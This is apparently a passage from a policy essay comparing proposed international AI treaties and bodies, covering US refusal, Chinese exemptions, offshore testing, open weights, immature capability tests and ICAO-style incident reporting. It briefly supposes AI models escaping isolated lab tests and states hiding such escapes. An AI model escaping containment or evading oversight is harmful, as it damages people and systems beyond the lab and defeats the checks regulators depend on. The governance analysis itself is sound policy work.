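| IAIO | Members must restrict trade with the US, and probably won't | China loses its certificate if isolation is a minimum requirement | The developer loses certified markets, if the rules count where it tests | Large firms avoid the model; other users keep it |
| Conditional treaty | Institutes cannot pause US labs | Institutes can pause the lab, if China obeys them | Works only if the home state's law follows the company | Too late for a pause |
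| ICAO for AI | US labs have no duty, though some may comply in order to sell abroad | The difference stands, unless the treaty forbids it | Little effect before release | Little effect |
| UN-centred framework | The US has no duty | China probably keeps its difference | Few non-members to move to, but weak duties everywhere | Little effect |
| US-China bargain | No bargain | China isolates its tests or the bargain collapses | Works if both governments control their companies abroad | No effect on a third country |
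| Standards Authority | Covers the US developers that join | No effect on Chinese developers | Covers its members wherever they test | No effect on developers outside it |

The IAIO is the strongest of the designs based on agreements between states, but it works best against small states that don't join. The Standards Authority has the least legal power of the designs, but only it would reach American developers if their government refused to take part.

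### If the United States stays out

If the US were uncertified, the IAIO's trade rule would cover an enormous range of goods. Suppose engineers in a member state used an American model to write the software for a car. The car's supply chain would then contain AI from an uncertified state, so the other 59 members would have to refuse the car. The same could apply to drugs designed with American models, and to most new software. Members would block one another's exports as well as American ones.

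A single member could not easily ignore such a rule, because it would lose its certificate. But applying the rule would wreck the members' own economies, so all of them would want relief at once and could vote to suspend it. Washington would therefore not worry much about the threat.

The global minimum corporate tax is a recent case in which a powerful state refused a rule and won an exemption for its companies, while the rule survived for almost everyone else. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15%. If a company's home government taxed it less than that, other countries could collect the difference, so a government gained little by staying out. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* slightly overstates the damage when it says that the effort "unravelled" when President Trump withdrew the US, since dozens of countries still apply the tax. But Congress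 threatened a retaliatory tax, and in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from the parts of the system that other countries would have collected. The wider group accepted the exemption in January 2026.

An IAIO would probably also leave State B bound and the US exempt. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could start first and expand later, which seems sensible if the group also starts with smaller penalties, such as limits on government purchases. The US might still campaign against the project. Under its July 2025 AI Action Plan, US agencies are to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

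The conditional treaty has a worse problem, because its members would let foreign institutes pause their developers while American rivals carried on. That gives any country with a promising developer a good reason not to join. From the start, the founders could require members to isolate tests and report breaches, but delay the power to pause until both the US and China had ratified. The early duties are light enough that a country could accept them even if its main competitors did not.

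US refusal may also be less complete than it looks. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, and the president has to send it to the Senate first. Overriding a veto of an ordinary bill takes 67 senators and 290 House members, so a strong AI law is unlikely for now. But Wiblin sees unclear signs that majorities that large might support compulsory incident reports to Congress. If those reports also reached the international body, the US could reject the treaty and still carry out half of the containment standard.

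Many Americans who oppose binding rules fear that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind the US, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from the outputs of American models, from published ideas and sometimes from stolen secrets. If American developers held models back for longer, their Chinese rivals would have less to learn from, so the gap might hardly shrink. These estimates are rough and do not address the Trump administration's objection to foreign control. But they suggest that the US is unlikely to lose its lead by isolating tests, which delays a release far less than a long safety review would.

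### If China joins on its own terms

Suppose China joins and files the same difference on isolation as State A, allowing connected tests if developers monitor the traffic. Under rules copied from ICAO, the difference would stand. The IAIO could instead make isolation a condition of certification. China could then keep its rule but would not get the certificate or the trade that came with it.

How much this mattered to China would depend largely on whether the US joined. VOA notes that Washington restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China but licenses some, such as Nvidia's H200. If the US were a member, the IAIO could offer China more chips in return for isolated tests. If it stayed out, the other members would have much less to offer, and Washington could sell China the chips without asking about its labs.

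China would have a reasonable complaint if the US wrote the certification rules and also controlled the chips, because it would suspect that no amount of isolation would be enough. Published tests, mixed audit teams, and a fixed promise, made before China joined, of what a certificate would entitle its holder to would all help.

Under the US-China bargain, the US could respond to the same dispute more bluntly, by refusing any deal that lacked isolation or by restoring connected testing at home if China stopped isolating its own tests. The threat is believable because the US would lose nothing by it, but carrying it out would leave the rest of the world facing uncontained labs in both countries.

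### Moving the test, and publishing the model

A developer could escape State A's law without moving its staff. Its engineers could log in to rented computers in State B and run the dangerous test there the same afternoon.

The IAIO could handle this case well if its rules carefully define "AI from" uncertified states, which it would restrict. The phrase could mean a model that a company trained, tested or merely sold from there. The rules should cover any state where a dangerous test takes place. The developer would then lose every certified market by trying to save a little on isolation. Members would give up very little, since State B is not the US and its other exports would be mostly unaffected.

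State A could also forbid companies based there to direct an uncontained test anywhere in the world, just as countries that joined the OECD's 1997 anti-bribery convention prosecute their own companies for bribing officials abroad. It would need a way to detect violations. Belfield suggests regular usage reports from data centres, which could help a regulator notice when a developer's testing at home suddenly dropped. A contract with the Standards Authority would also bind the developer abroad, since a company's promise about its own conduct applies wherever the computers are.

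Almost every design fails if a developer publishes its model's weights, partly because publishing them doesn't violate the containment standard. The developer could run every dangerous test in perfect isolation, report every breach on time, and then put the model on the internet, where anyone could download it and run it on a connected machine the next day. The founders would need a separate standard on when developers may release weights, and a developer in a non-member state would have no duty to follow that one either.

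A ban on the published model would do little to stop a small company that altered and renamed it. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* points out that most of China's top models have open weights, that many American firms rely on them, and that China's home market would sustain its developers even if the US managed to enforce a ban. That seems right, and import rules are unsuited to models that users can download in a few hours.

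Members can do more before the release. Limits on chips slow the training of the next open model, and better security at the leading labs makes their work harder to copy. If ChinaTalk's estimate is about right, governments also get roughly half a year's warning, because a dangerous skill will usually appear in a closed American model first. They could use that time to fix the software that such a model can break into, which would protect State A's hospitals even if State B never signed an agreement.

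### Aeroplanes have to land

The aviation model works largely because an airline cannot serve a foreign city without landing there. The local government can then check the plane's papers, inspect it and refuse to let it leave. Every airliner also has a registration number, and airliners cannot be copied quickly in large numbers.

AI developers depend much less on foreign permission. They can use their best model inside the company, sell it only at home, or let foreigners copy it. A model that never leaves the lab is like an experimental plane that never leaves its hangar, except that an accident while testing the model could damage computers on another continent.

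The aviation analogy holds fairly well for closed models sold over the internet. To use one, a hospital in State A needs an account, a contract and regular payments, all of which State A can forbid. State A can therefore block a foreign company's closed model much as it can bar a foreign airline. These controls don't work for published weights, which anyone can copy for free. A body that copied ICAO would control the companies that sell closed models abroad, but it would need other methods for the rest.

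ICAO also shows that a technical body can survive without a leading power. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970, 23 years after the organisation began its work. In the meantime, the other members kept writing standards, and Soviet airliners still had to follow local rules when they flew to London or Paris. But ICAO could wait for the Soviet Union because Soviet crashes mostly killed people on Soviet planes. An AI body cannot wait as safely for the United States or China, because an unsafe AI system built in either country could harm people elsewhere who never used it.

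### Standards before good measurements

Aviation regulators can measure many of the things they regulate. For example, they know how much load a wing must bear and can test one until it breaks. No comparable test exists for the risks of a frontier model. Scholefield and colleagues call testing models' abilities an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a question can significantly alter a model's score, and nobody can foresee every dangerous skill that testers should look for. Scholefield and colleagues also quote the UK's AI institute as saying that such tests cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

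Righetti, a researcher, argues that a model's poor test results are stronger evidence that it is safe than good results are that it is dangerous. A model that cannot answer difficult questions about biology is probably not much help to someone making a weapon, but one that answers them well may still be unable to guide a beginner through the laboratory work. Righetti prefers tests whose results are hard to dispute, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with a model can do what non-experts without one cannot. Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed their own treaty, want developers to prove that a model is safe before going further. Regulators would then not have to prove that it is dangerous, but developers would have to use much the same weak tests.

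Computing power is easier to measure, but people disagree about how much should trigger the rules. In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The IAIO plan suggests 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's current threshold. Any threshold will also need frequent changes as algorithms improve.

These problems weaken the conditional treaty most. Its institutes would have to order a company to stop a project worth billions of dollars, based on tests whose meaning experts dispute. The company's government would challenge the result, and might well be right. The methods have improved since Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025, but a disputed score is still a weak basis for such an order.

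Compliance with the containment standard is easier to check, because an inspector can find out whether a test machine can send files to the outside world without knowing how dangerous the model is. Governments can therefore require isolation and reporting while scientists improve the measurements of danger. Someone still has to decide which tests count as dangerous, but the list can be cautious, because isolating a harmless test wastes only some time and equipment.

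ICAO also lacked mature measurements when it adopted its first annexes in 1948. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air because repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked the metal. Regulators learned from these and later accidents, and flight recorders became compulsory only afterwards. This history is a decent reply to the claim that AI standards must wait for better science, but it assumes that early AI disasters will be small enough to learn from and that somebody will report them.

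### What a refusing state might still want

Even the rivals of 1944 wanted pilots and air traffic controllers to understand each other. AI companies have a similar interest in systems that work together. For one company's agent to book a hospital appointment through another's, both agents need to be able to prove who they are acting for. Developers would also like an audit in one country to count in 20 others. An international body could offer these benefits to American and Chinese companies without first settling who should lead in AI.

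Interoperability gives companies a reason to participate, but not to isolate dangerous models. A company can adopt a shared format for agents' identities and still test dangerous models on an open network. To give companies a reason to isolate them, the body could recognise a developer's audits only if the developer also meets the containment standard. Recognition would have to be worth more to developers than the burden of complying, which is plausible for isolation and reporting but not for long delays.

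Incident reporting is the aviation safety practice that transfers most easily to AI. Under ICAO's rules, accident investigations are meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Many countries also limit how courts and employers can use a pilot's honest report of a mistake. State A could promise not to fine developers for honest errors they report within 72 hours, and fine them heavily for errors they hide. The promise should not cover gross negligence or a developer that reports the same careless error every month.

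AI incident counts also need a common definition. Documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference's framework report. The figures come from an OECD monitor based on news reports, so some of the increase reflects greater press coverage of AI. They mix privacy complaints with security failures, and nobody knows how often AI is used, so an incident rate can't be calculated. ICAO can calculate accidents per million flights because its members agree on what an accident is and count the flights. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr also want a shared system for monitoring and reporting incidents, according to PYMNTS.

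A government that rejects every other part of the treaty could still join such a system, because it would learn about flaws in software that its own developers use. The body could share full technical reports only with governments that supply their own, while sending urgent warnings to everyone. The US and China have already agreed to set up a communication line for major incidents, so both are familiar with the idea of telling a rival about an accident.

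The Soviet example is discouraging, however, because the government hid many domestic air crashes for decades, even as its airliners followed other countries' rules abroad. A state that joined only for the warnings could similarly hide AI models' escapes from its labs. Without auditors, the other members might find out only when a model reached their own computers.
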